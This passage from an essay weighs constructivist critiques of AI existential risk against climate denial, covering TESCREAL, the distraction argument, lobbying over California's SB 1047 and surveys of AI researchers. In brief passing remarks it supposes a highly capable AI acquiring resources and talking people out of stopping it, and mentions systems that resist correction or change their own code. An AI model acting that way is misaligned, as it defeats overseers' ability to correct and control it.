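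Sheila Jasanoff and Hilton Simmet, also writing in 2017, were less worried about the standing of experts than about how governments reason in public. They rejected the idea that people had lost an earlier age of truth. They wanted governments to explain who had produced the facts behind a policy, whose concerns they were responding to, and what chance others had to discuss the facts before the matter was settled. Citizens who know this can make a better guess about whom to trust, and the proposal does not ask scholars to hide any of the work behind a finding.

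Open procedures are an incomplete reply to denialists. American lobbyists already had chances to object, and used them to keep the discussion going. Even a government that explains its reasons carefully has to refuse, at some point, to hear the same objection again. To refuse fairly, it needs to know that the objection is bad, and open procedures only help people find this out.

### Fuller's reply

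Steve Fuller took the deniers' success as confirmation that the field's methods worked, so he saw no reason for embarrassment. In 2017 he wrote that it was puzzling that STS scholars recoiled from those methods whenever climate change deniers or creationists used them effectively.

Fuller has a point about consistency. Scholars who believe that funding and rhetoric influence scientists cannot drop that belief just because Senator Inhofe shares it. But a method can work by persuading an audience or by helping people find out what is true, and Fuller showed only that this one persuades. If a lawyer can win acquittals for both guilty and innocent clients with the same speech, the speech is effective, but the jury should ignore it. A method that served climatologists and deniers equally well would be like the promoted claim in the Bayesian example, where the reader ends at 0.3 because the evidence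 would have been the same either way. The deniers' success is therefore a reason for the public to give such arguments less weight.

### The danger of self-censorship

If foreseeable misuse counts against publishing, scholars may hide sound findings. The blog post *Climate Change arguments from the Left* asks whether some left-wing critiques damage the planet so much that social scientists should avoid them. Its example is a 2001 article in which Demeritt argued for a full study of how politics and culture influence climate models.

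Suppose Demeritt had found a real weakness in the models and kept quiet about it. Modellers would have lost the chance to correct it, and governments would have gone on planning with a worse forecast. If anyone found out, he would also have harmed the climate scientists, because readers would know that somebody had suppressed results unfavourable to climate science. In the Bayesian example, that discovery lowered the probability from 0.3 to 0.125. A sceptic who quotes a published weakness has to argue that it matters, but one who uncovers a hidden weakness can suggest that there are many more.

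Nobody can study everything, so it makes sense for scholars to consider who is likely to benefit before they start a study. Bammer and Martin did nothing wrong when they worried about who would use a symmetrical study of injured workers, and choosing a different subject for that reason is not suppression. Once a scholar has a sound result, the case for publishing it is much stronger, though she can still decide how to present it. She has no duty to publish remarks that her research does not support. Wynne and Shackley could have left "if it exists" out of their 1995 paper without losing any of their findings about climate models.

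## Which critiques of AI risk are constructivist, and what do they claim?

A constructivist critique of AI risk explains why people worry about advanced AI by pointing to the narratives, funding, institutions or ideologies behind the worry. Many objections to AI risk don't do this. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) collects arguments from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show. One guest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that human-level AI would arrive gradually, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers would make AI safe the way they did jet engines, through decades of small improvements. Another guest argued that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around and feel threatened by machines that might surpass them.

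Objections like LeCun's, that a predicted capability or failure is unlikely, are technical, not constructivist, even when they are wrong. They would be just as true or false if nobody had ever worried about AI, whereas the other guest's argument is entirely about the people who worry.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct another technical objection, that people would have several chances to prevent an AI system from destroying humanity. They would first have to build it, give it control of the resources it runs on, let it near dangerous weapons and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later chances may not help much, because a system far more capable than people could acquire resources by itself and talk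 people out of intervening. Neither side mentions anybody's funding or beliefs.

Technical objections can also go out of date. Fridman recorded the interviews between 2018 and April 2025, so anyone who repeats a guest's claim that AI systems are too narrow to be dangerous has to check it against current systems. An explanation based on status anxiety doesn't need this check, because it isn't about what the systems can do.

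### Who built the AI safety field?

Some critics study the organisations behind concern about AI risk. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety researchers as an epistemic culture, a group with its own ways of producing and passing on what it counts as knowledge. They trace three ideas that brought several communities together: existential risk, AI safety, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. They also examine how these ideas developed and spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions.

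This is the kind of work Latour and Woolgar did at the Salk Institute, and it implies very little about whether the danger is real, since cancer charities also award prizes and advise students on careers. It does matter to anyone counting endorsements, because if the same circle of people makes the forecasts, writes the papers and judges the competitions, their endorsements are no more independent than those of the ten institutes with one donor. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths would be criticism from people outside the circle.

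The idea of AI risk predates effective altruism by about fifty years, so the movement's organisations cannot be its source. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that as machines became more capable, the "catastrophe" of their dominance was coming nearer. Effective altruist donors may still be the reason so many people now work on the problem.

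In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make a milder critique, objecting to the use of "AI safety" as another term for preventing existential risk. They think this shuts out researchers who approach safety differently, misleads the public, and leads people who doubt existential risk to resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers and sorted the dangers those papers addressed into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that a system handles badly. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction or change their own code.

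Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh still call existential risk an important consideration, and want researchers and governments to draw more on ordinary safety engineering, as in aviation. They searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and left out web forums such as LessWrong, where, as they acknowledge, much of the discussion takes place. This search was bound to find plenty of engineering, so their review is better evidence of the field's breadth than of its balance.

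### Visions of the future

Other scholars study the stories people tell about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses the STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff's concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, that institutions support, and that people expect science and technology to bring about. Oldenburg and Papyshev think such visions affect which policies governments consider.

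They compared three groups, using one text for each. The first group worries about existential risk. Its text is *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments prevent it. The second group, accelerationists, want AI to develop as fast as possible. Their text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen. The third group, critical AI scholars, concentrate on present harms such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. Their text is the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

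Oldenburg and Papyshev asked four questions about each text: what future it describes; who wins or loses in that future and which values the text emphasises; what role it gives to science and technology; and how far it presents the future as something people can still change. MIRI fears that everybody will lose, including whoever controls the technology at first, and wants an international "off switch". Andreessen believes that technology can solve any material problem and that regulators hinder it. DAIR wants the communities that technology affects to help design it and to be paid for their part in research, and it regards refusing to build a harmful system as a legitimate choice.

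The main finding is that all three manifestos are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. But a future that depends on a remedy isn't fixed. A doctor who says an infection will be fatal without antibiotics is not a fatalist, and the patient needs to know whether the doctor is right. Whether MIRI's warning is right depends on how advanced AI systems would behave, which nobody can learn by comparing manifestos.

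Oldenburg and Papyshev's advice depends on whether the danger is real, which they do not try to settle. They reject "speculative dogmatism" and want governments to judge policies by observable outcomes, monitor AI systems continuously and reclassify them as experience accumulates. This is sensible for a biased hiring program, which a government can correct after the first complaints. But if MIRI is right, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to learn from it. The advice therefore assumes that MIRI is probably wrong, which they have not shown.

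Smaller problems are that one text is little evidence about a movement and that the description of the critical scholars is uneven. Oldenburg and Papyshev call these scholars pro-regulation and credit them with informing the European Union's AI Act, but also write that some of them consider reform futile. They acknowledge that they do not know how any of these visions reaches policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route.

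A study of this kind can also describe beliefs without disputing them. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and used computers to analyse millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found disputes over how developers make AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down. They attribute the competing descriptions partly to practical difficulties, such as keeping up with the news, talking to people outside the field and deciding who is responsible for the consequences. An engineer may call AI a tool because her family understands the word, but that doesn't make the description false.

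### TESCREAL

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a group of ideologies motivates the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can do. They call the group TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements hope that technology will transform human beings or take them into space, and longtermists think that duties to the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Gebru and Torres trace the whole group to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

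The ancestry is weak evidence about the danger, because people influenced by these movements might have feared AGI whether or not it was dangerous. It also can't explain why some people expect abundance from AGI and others expect extinction, because Gebru and Torres find the same ideologies in both groups.

Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can test whether an AGI is safe, because nobody has specified what it is for. Engineers, by contrast, test a bridge for the loads it will carry. This technical objection to building AGI does not depend on the history of eugenics. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead. They have little sympathy for MIRI's fears, but they and MIRI both want companies to stop trying to build a machine that can do everything.

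### The distraction argument

According to the distraction argument, talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Buttel and Taylor made a similar complaint about global warming, which they thought distracted people from conflicts between rich and poor. The argument is about the effects of a belief, so someone who thinks the danger is real can still make it. It becomes a constructivist critique when the critic adds that people spread the fear to distract. Gebru did this in 2023, when she described the existential threat as a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies.

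Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics mostly made the argument in the media, where nobody had set it out carefully. They reconstructed it from a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and a news report that quoted Gebru. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He has a side in the dispute, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

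Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion that it does distract from this harm follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues examine whether the premises are true. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

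Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investors, and that the boom then made people more worried about catastrophe. They accept that executives are prominent in policy discussions, but attribute this to the executives' existing wealth and power. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down, and many academics and politicians with nothing to gain signed the same public statement on extinction as the AI executives.

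They find little sign that companies talk mainly about the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. Frightening the public about future systems would also be a risky way to avoid regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

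They argue that the second premise fails because attention is not fixed, and worry about one kind of risk can make people more alert to others. They concede that some distraction is possible. Someone concerned about present harms might want developers to remove racist material from training data first, while someone concerned about extinction might consider that ineffective. Overall, they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

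Swoboda and colleagues are most convincing about causes, since the critics offer little evidence that fear of extinction brought in the investors or gave the executives their influence. The rest of their case is a handful of examples, mostly American and from 2023 and 2024, which show that politicians and companies paid some attention to present harms, but not how much they would have paid if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators, as evidence that it preferred to suppress discussion of all harms. But a company could suppress that discussion privately while talking about distant dangers in public.

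In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether news about AI catastrophe distracts the public from AI's present harms. They showed people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about ministers' time or research budgets, where an hour or a dollar spent on one problem is unavailable for the other. A critic who thinks a particular summit or agency neglected present harms could still be right, but would need its agenda and accounts to show it.

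Most people who make the distraction argument want more regulation. The *Nature* editorial says that talk of doom weakens calls for it, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants action on misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. Their demands would be just as reasonable if the risk of extinction were high. The editorial also warns that the doomsday story encourages nations to race for AI-powered weapons, making a catastrophic conflict more likely, so it seems to accept that AI could cause a catastrophe.

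### How often do people argue this way?

The December 2025 version of a study by Truong and colleagues gives a rough measure of podcast guests' views on AI. Two language models separately broke down the views in transcripts of 463 episodes into conclusions and the premises that supported them, and a third model compared and combined the results. This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Of the 82 about extinction, 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral.

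They then paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction with every pessimistic one and looked for where the reasoning first diverged. In the 1,072 pairs that really disagreed, the first divergence was over a claim about cause and effect 37% of the time and over a moral claim only about 1% of the time. They saw a more general disagreement behind many of the causal ones, about whether people design what an AI system does or its behaviour emerges in ways nobody can foresee.

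A revised version from September 2026 catalogues 101 optimistic chains of reasoning about existential risk, so the constructivist ones can be counted. In two, the fear of AI is attributed to culture, mainly a century of fiction about robots taking over. In one it is attributed to the status anxiety of prominent men, and in another it is compared to a new religion. In four more, the claim is that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out real concerns. By comparison, 50 chains are about how fast AI could become powerful or whether people could control it. Ten guests argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

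Even the few constructivist arguments are partly technical. The guest who compared fear of AI to religion complained that believers invent a mechanism when someone asks how the catastrophe would happen. If they do, the objection is a good one, and the comparison to religion insults them without strengthening it.

The pessimists also explained their opponents' beliefs. In six of their 115 chains, they attributed the neglect of AI safety to complacency, wishful thinking or denial among researchers and institutions. That is about the same proportion as the optimists' four chains about culture, status and religion. This is also critique in Latour's sense, and a researcher with good technical reasons for thinking AI is safe would find it just as irritating.

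The podcast is a poor place to look for constructivist scholars. Academics and technology executives make up more than 60% of the guests who discussed AI risk, and about 88% of those guests are men. The models also kept only conclusions about AI's risks and effects, so they may have dropped remarks that were only about the people who worry about AI. The low count is therefore better evidence of how people in and around the technology industry argue than of how sociologists do. The two groups also want different things from the government. Gebru, Torres and Kaltheuner want companies to answer for the systems they already sell, while the guest who called the fear of AI a religion objected to that fear's influence on regulation.

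## Have companies and their allies used these critiques against AI regulation?

Companies that build AI have a reason to oppose rules that would cost them money, and people who doubt that AI is dangerous have given them plenty of arguments. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute saw early on that companies might use these arguments against regulation. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims. Its main example of politicised scepticism is the tobacco industry's campaign.

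In 2018 Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism about superintelligence. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most did not attack the scholars they disagreed with. But he expected companies would want to protect their profits if AI became lucrative and governments threatened to restrict it, and he thought a campaign of doubt could work even better than earlier ones, for several reasons. The people who understood AI best were building it, as if the agronomists who grew tobacco had also studied whether it caused cancer. Many computer scientists were already sceptical because they remembered the field losing funding after earlier predictions failed, so companies would not need to pay for sceptics. Nobody could settle the question by experimenting on a technology that did not exist yet. Some of the companies also owned the search engines and social networks where people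 would read about the issue.

Baum's distinction depends on motives, which are hard to observe, but opponents' statements and citations are easier to check. The three grades of evidence that Hansson used for climate denial are useful here too: similar arguments, critics who took the industry's side, and acknowledged borrowing.

### Andreessen's essay

The investor Marc Andreessen came closest to a full constructivist critique. In June 2023 his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He told an interviewer that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

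Andreessen traced the fear of AI to old stories about technology turning on its makers, from Prometheus to *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films. He called AI risk a "cult" and compared it to religious sects that expect the end of the world. He said that professional AI safety experts and AI ethicists "are paid to be doomers". He also borrowed a model from economists, who divide the supporters of a reform into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the prohibition of alcohol in the United States. Baptists sincerely believe in the ban, while Bootleggers support it because they profit from it. Andreessen thought the Bootleggers usually win, and that in AI they would achieve regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

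Andreessen did not rely on these explanations alone. He wrote that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and he gave two reasons for thinking the danger was not real. The first was that AI is not alive and so cannot want to kill anyone. This is a weak argument, since a chess program is not alive either and still reliably beats people. The second was that nobody had proposed a testable hypothesis or said how people would know when they were entering the danger zone. That is a fair demand, and it has nothing to do with cults or salaries. He then went back to questioning motives, which he said he would not normally do.

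The remark about salaries, like the solar panel manufacturer's enthusiasm for global warming, is hardly evidence either way. It also applies to Andreessen himself. The following year, his firm told a California senator that it had investments in nearly 100 AI developers (a16z, 2024), so by the same reasoning he was paid to be an optimist. Latour had noticed that critics exempt whatever they love from critique, and Andreessen did not apply his rule to himself or to the engineers his firm backs, whom he called "heroes, every one".

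Andreessen cited economists, a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann and Wikipedia's article on millenarianism, but no academic critic of AI risk. He also attacked people who worry about present harms. He called efforts to stop AI systems from producing hate speech and misinformation the work of "thought police", and he included "AI ethicist" in his list of paid doomers. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues at DAIR would have been among his targets.

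Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reported, however, that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". This shows that a prominent opponent of regulation knew a constructivist label, which is more than Hansson could show for most climate denialists. But Andreessen proudly applied the label to himself and did not use the argument behind it. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* points out that Gebru and Torres apply the term to both him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Andreessen could hardly have used their argument against Yudkowsky's fears without discrediting his own hopes.

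Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October 2023. In the passage quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), he argued that AI "can save lives — if we let it". This argument is about the benefits that regulation would prevent, and its strength doesn't depend on why people fear AI.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, developers of these models would have had to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, and could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. The debate over the bill is therefore a good place to look for companies trying to defeat a law by explaining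 away the fear of AI.

a16z's letter of 2 August 2024 to Wiener did not use these critiques. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote the fourteen-page letter, which does not mention cults, myths or anyone's salary. He argued that many start-ups already spent more than $100 million on training, that Chinese companies were catching up, that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with commerce between states, and that it would discourage developers from releasing models openly. He also repeated a point from Andreessen's essay, that the worst things people might do with AI are already crimes, and objected to Wiener calling the firm and its allies fearmongers.

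The different audiences may explain the change. Andreessen was writing for the public, whereas Ramaswamy was answering Wiener, who had drafted the bill and would not have been persuaded to amend it by being told he belonged to a cult.

Some of the bill's opponents did mislead people, though more about the law than the science. SB 1047 required developers to describe their models' risks in a statement signed under penalty of perjury. Ramaswamy admitted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but worried that executives would have to guess which risks to include. Dozens of founders went much further in a letter organised by Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, calls this flatly untrue. Ramaswamy's own description of perjury supports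 that verdict, since a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury.

Eight trade associations and policy groups did attack the evidence, in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They told Governor Gavin Newsom that the harms in question were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also quoted a summary of academic research which concluded that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity" because they cannot learn or acquire skills independently. This is a technical claim about what the models can do. The demand for real-world examples would rule out acting on a forecast, as would the similar demand the Competitive Enterprise Institute made about climate change in 2003.

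### Who cited scholars?

Two members of Congress borrowed most clearly from scholars. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents San Jose, was her party's senior member on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she complained that SB 1047 was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. Her complaint is close to the distraction argument. She cited a paper by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues to support her point about the lack of evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties.

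Twelve days later Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat, sent the speaker of the state assembly a letter with more footnotes (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They cited the linguist Emily Bender, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, and said her 2023 testimony to the science committee had "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047". They cited Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe to show that researchers disagreed about what AI safety covers. They also cited a statistical paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that sudden jumps in models' abilities can come from the way researchers measure them.

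These footnotes are evidence of acknowledged borrowing, which Hansson hardly ever found for climate denial. But they do not show politicians explaining away the fear of AI. Schaeffer's paper is technical, Kapoor's is about evidence, and Lofgren and Eshoo used Raji and Dobbe to argue that the field was too unsettled to support a strict law. The two politicians did not attribute the concern to funding or ideology, and they did not oppose regulation in general. Lofgren wrote that she firmly supported AI governance, and both backed the bill's protection for whistleblowers.

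Business groups then cited the politicians. CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, reported Lofgren's complaint about hypothetical risks under a headline about opposition to the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter in a footnote of its own letter to Newsom. NetChoice and its co-signatories quoted a letter from eight California members of Congress, including Lofgren and Eshoo. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that the members criticised the bill in that letter for focusing on the most extreme harms imaginable and neglecting deepfakes and disinformation.

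NetChoice and its allies used only part of the distraction argument. Lofgren had contrasted hypothetical catastrophes with discrimination and other harms that people were already suffering. The business groups contrasted theoretical catastrophes with what they called "all too real" damage to "California's innovation economy", and they did not ask Newsom for a law against discrimination. Someone who had made the distraction argument to get such a law would have found these groups using half of it to avoid any law. Jasanoff had a similar experience when company toxicologists quoted her to argue against chemical regulation.

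OpenAI joined the opposition on 21 August. It told Wiener in a letter that it supported federal regulation (OpenAI, 2024), and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says California's AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) gives its main objections as harm to innovation and to American competitiveness. OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress* quotes Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, as saying that it was joining other developers, experts and members of California's congressional delegation. *Lies and deception* complains that the letter contained few real arguments and relied on the politicians' opposition instead. If so, the politicians helped OpenAI mainly through their reputation, which lobbyists could not have matched, as Democrats from the industry's home state with a record of wanting AI regulated.

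Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Lofgren praised the decision and repeated that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Fortune (2024) gave a16z much of the credit, calling its campaign a "winning crusade". These letters don't show how much the distraction argument contributed, since Newsom heard it together with warnings about jobs, start-ups and China. But the case reverses the usual complaint, because here people appealed to present harms to stop a law about future ones.

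None of this makes the scholars opponents of regulation. The nearest equivalent to Wildavsky, who was both a theorist and a denialist, is Andreessen, an investor. Gebru and Torres want companies held to account. James O'Sullivan, of University College Cork, argues in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that stories about superintelligence "perform very intentional political work", and he thinks American, British and European regulators have focused too much on speculative future systems. A lobbyist who wanted no rules for the largest models could quote O'Sullivan almost word for word, but would have to ignore that he objects to what governments have chosen to regulate, not to regulation itself.

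### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's adviser on AI, attributed the fear of AI to the interests behind it. He was responding to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark said in the essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). 404 Media quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

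Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He cited no scholar and did not say in these remarks whether Clark's fear was justified.

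Sacks's charge resembles Gebru's 2023 remark about a diversion, since both thought the industry was spreading fear for its own benefit. But Gebru thought the fear helped companies avoid responsibility for their products, while Sacks thought it helped one company get laws that would hurt its competitors. Sacks did not need Gebru's version, because, as with tobacco and climate denial, there was a closer source than the scholars. Andreessen, who was in the same business as Sacks, had made the argument about regulatory capture two years earlier and credited it to economists.

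Anthropic's replies were mostly about politics. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, while the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. A company could agree with the government on most subjects and still want rules that hurt its rivals, so such agreement does not answer Sacks.

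### Can anyone test the charge of capture?

Rules designed to protect large companies should cost small ones more in proportion to their size, which gives one way to test the charge. SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, and Transformer took this as a sign that the bill was aimed at the biggest companies. Ramaswamy answered that the exemption would soon mean little, and that large firms have "armies of lawyers" to deal with the paperwork. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might influence the regulator to protect their power.

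So opponents could see regulatory capture in the bill whether it covered small companies or exempted them. Each concern is reasonable by itself, but together they leave the bill's supporters, like Latour's football fan, with no reply that the critic will accept. Resolving this requires evidence that would differ depending on whether a company was seeking capture, such as what it asked legislators to change, or whether it would support a rule that cost it more than its rivals. Internal papers settled the question for tobacco and coal, but a post on X cannot settle it for Anthropic.

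It is hard to infer OpenAI's motives from its positions on regulation. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended that governments license AI systems above a certain capability level, but also said he opposed regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2023). Licences can keep out new competitors, so people had good reason to be suspicious. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Someone who thinks the company sought regulatory capture could still explain this by saying that it wanted only rules it could shape in Washington.

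Baum had suggested another possibility, which he compared to greenwashing. A company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid binding rules. Such a company would benefit from opposing a state law and asking for a federal one if Congress was unlikely to pass it, and Wiener complained that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks". But a company that sincerely wanted regulation and didn't want to follow fifty different state laws would have taken the same position. OpenAI's letter is therefore weak evidence for any of these explanations.

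By late 2025 the main participants had taken different positions on regulation. OpenAI had said it wanted binding federal rules and had fought the most prominent state bill. Sacks blamed Anthropic for the state laws that he, speaking for the administration, considered harmful. In July 2024 Meta decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union. Lofgren attributed this to Europe's precautionary rules, and both she and Ramaswamy told Wiener that the same thing could happen in California. Meta's decision served as a warning about the downsides of regulation without the company needing to call anyone a doomer.

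### How good was Baum's forecast?

Baum was right that the industry would begin to fight once a law threatened it, and that companies would not have to pay for all of their sceptics. Kapoor, Bender and Schaeffer had published or testified before SB 1047 became a national dispute, and Lofgren cited them without any company having to commission their work. Baum had warned that others could use honest scepticism for dishonest political purposes, and he advised sceptics to turn down speaking invitations if their remarks would serve mainly as a political tool. That advice would not have helped here, because Lofgren and Eshoo needed only a published paper and the record of a public hearing.

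The tone of the debate also changed as he had feared. In 2018 sceptics mostly did not attack scholars who worried about AI, and one apologised for quoting a comparison between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Donald Trump. In 2023 Andreessen compared people who worried about AI to the Manson Family.

The tobacco comparison has fitted badly in other ways. The tobacco companies agreed on a common line, whereas in 2025 an AI company and a venture capitalist in the White House were arguing in public. Doubt about the danger was also only one of the arguments against SB 1047, and a16z left its theory of why people were afraid, the most colourful one, out of its formal case. Baum considered that companies might talk up the danger to avoid regulation, but Anthropic was accused of doing so to obtain it.

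It is also uncertain whether Andreessen's scepticism was politicised in Baum's sense. He wrote the essay to influence Washington and had money at stake, but he may have believed all of it. The tobacco executive's memo settled that question for his own industry, and Luntz's memo nearly settled it for the Republicans he advised. Andreessen published his views under his own name, so readers have to judge them by asking whether an AI system needs to be alive to be dangerous and what would count as a test.

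## How far does the comparison with climate science hold for AI risk?

Calling someone who doubts AI risk a denialist implies that the evidence for AI risk is like the evidence for global warming. The table compares the two cases.

| | Global warming | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Climate scientists overwhelmingly accept that human activity is warming the climate | AI researchers disagree widely: a quarter put the probability at 1% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more |
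| Kind of evidence | Measurements and models of a process already under way | Tests of existing systems, recent incidents, and extrapolation to systems nobody has built |
| Interests | Fossil fuel companies mostly resisted the finding | AI companies profit from the technology, and many of their leaders and staff warn about it |
| Cost of waiting | Damage grows over decades, and late action still limits it | Unknown, because people might not recover from the first serious failure |

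### What do AI researchers agree on?

Climate scientists agreed on a finding they could test. If greenhouse gases were causing global warming, the lower atmosphere should warm while the stratosphere cooled, whereas a brighter sun should warm both. Measurements matched the pattern predicted for greenhouse gases. Surveys of AI researchers collect estimates of how likely an unprecedented event is, which are weaker than a tested finding.

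The research group AI Impacts runs the largest of these surveys. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

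AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more.

About one in ten of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. But staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Since the answers to two such similar questions differ by 56 years, respondents may not have firm views about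 extinction either.

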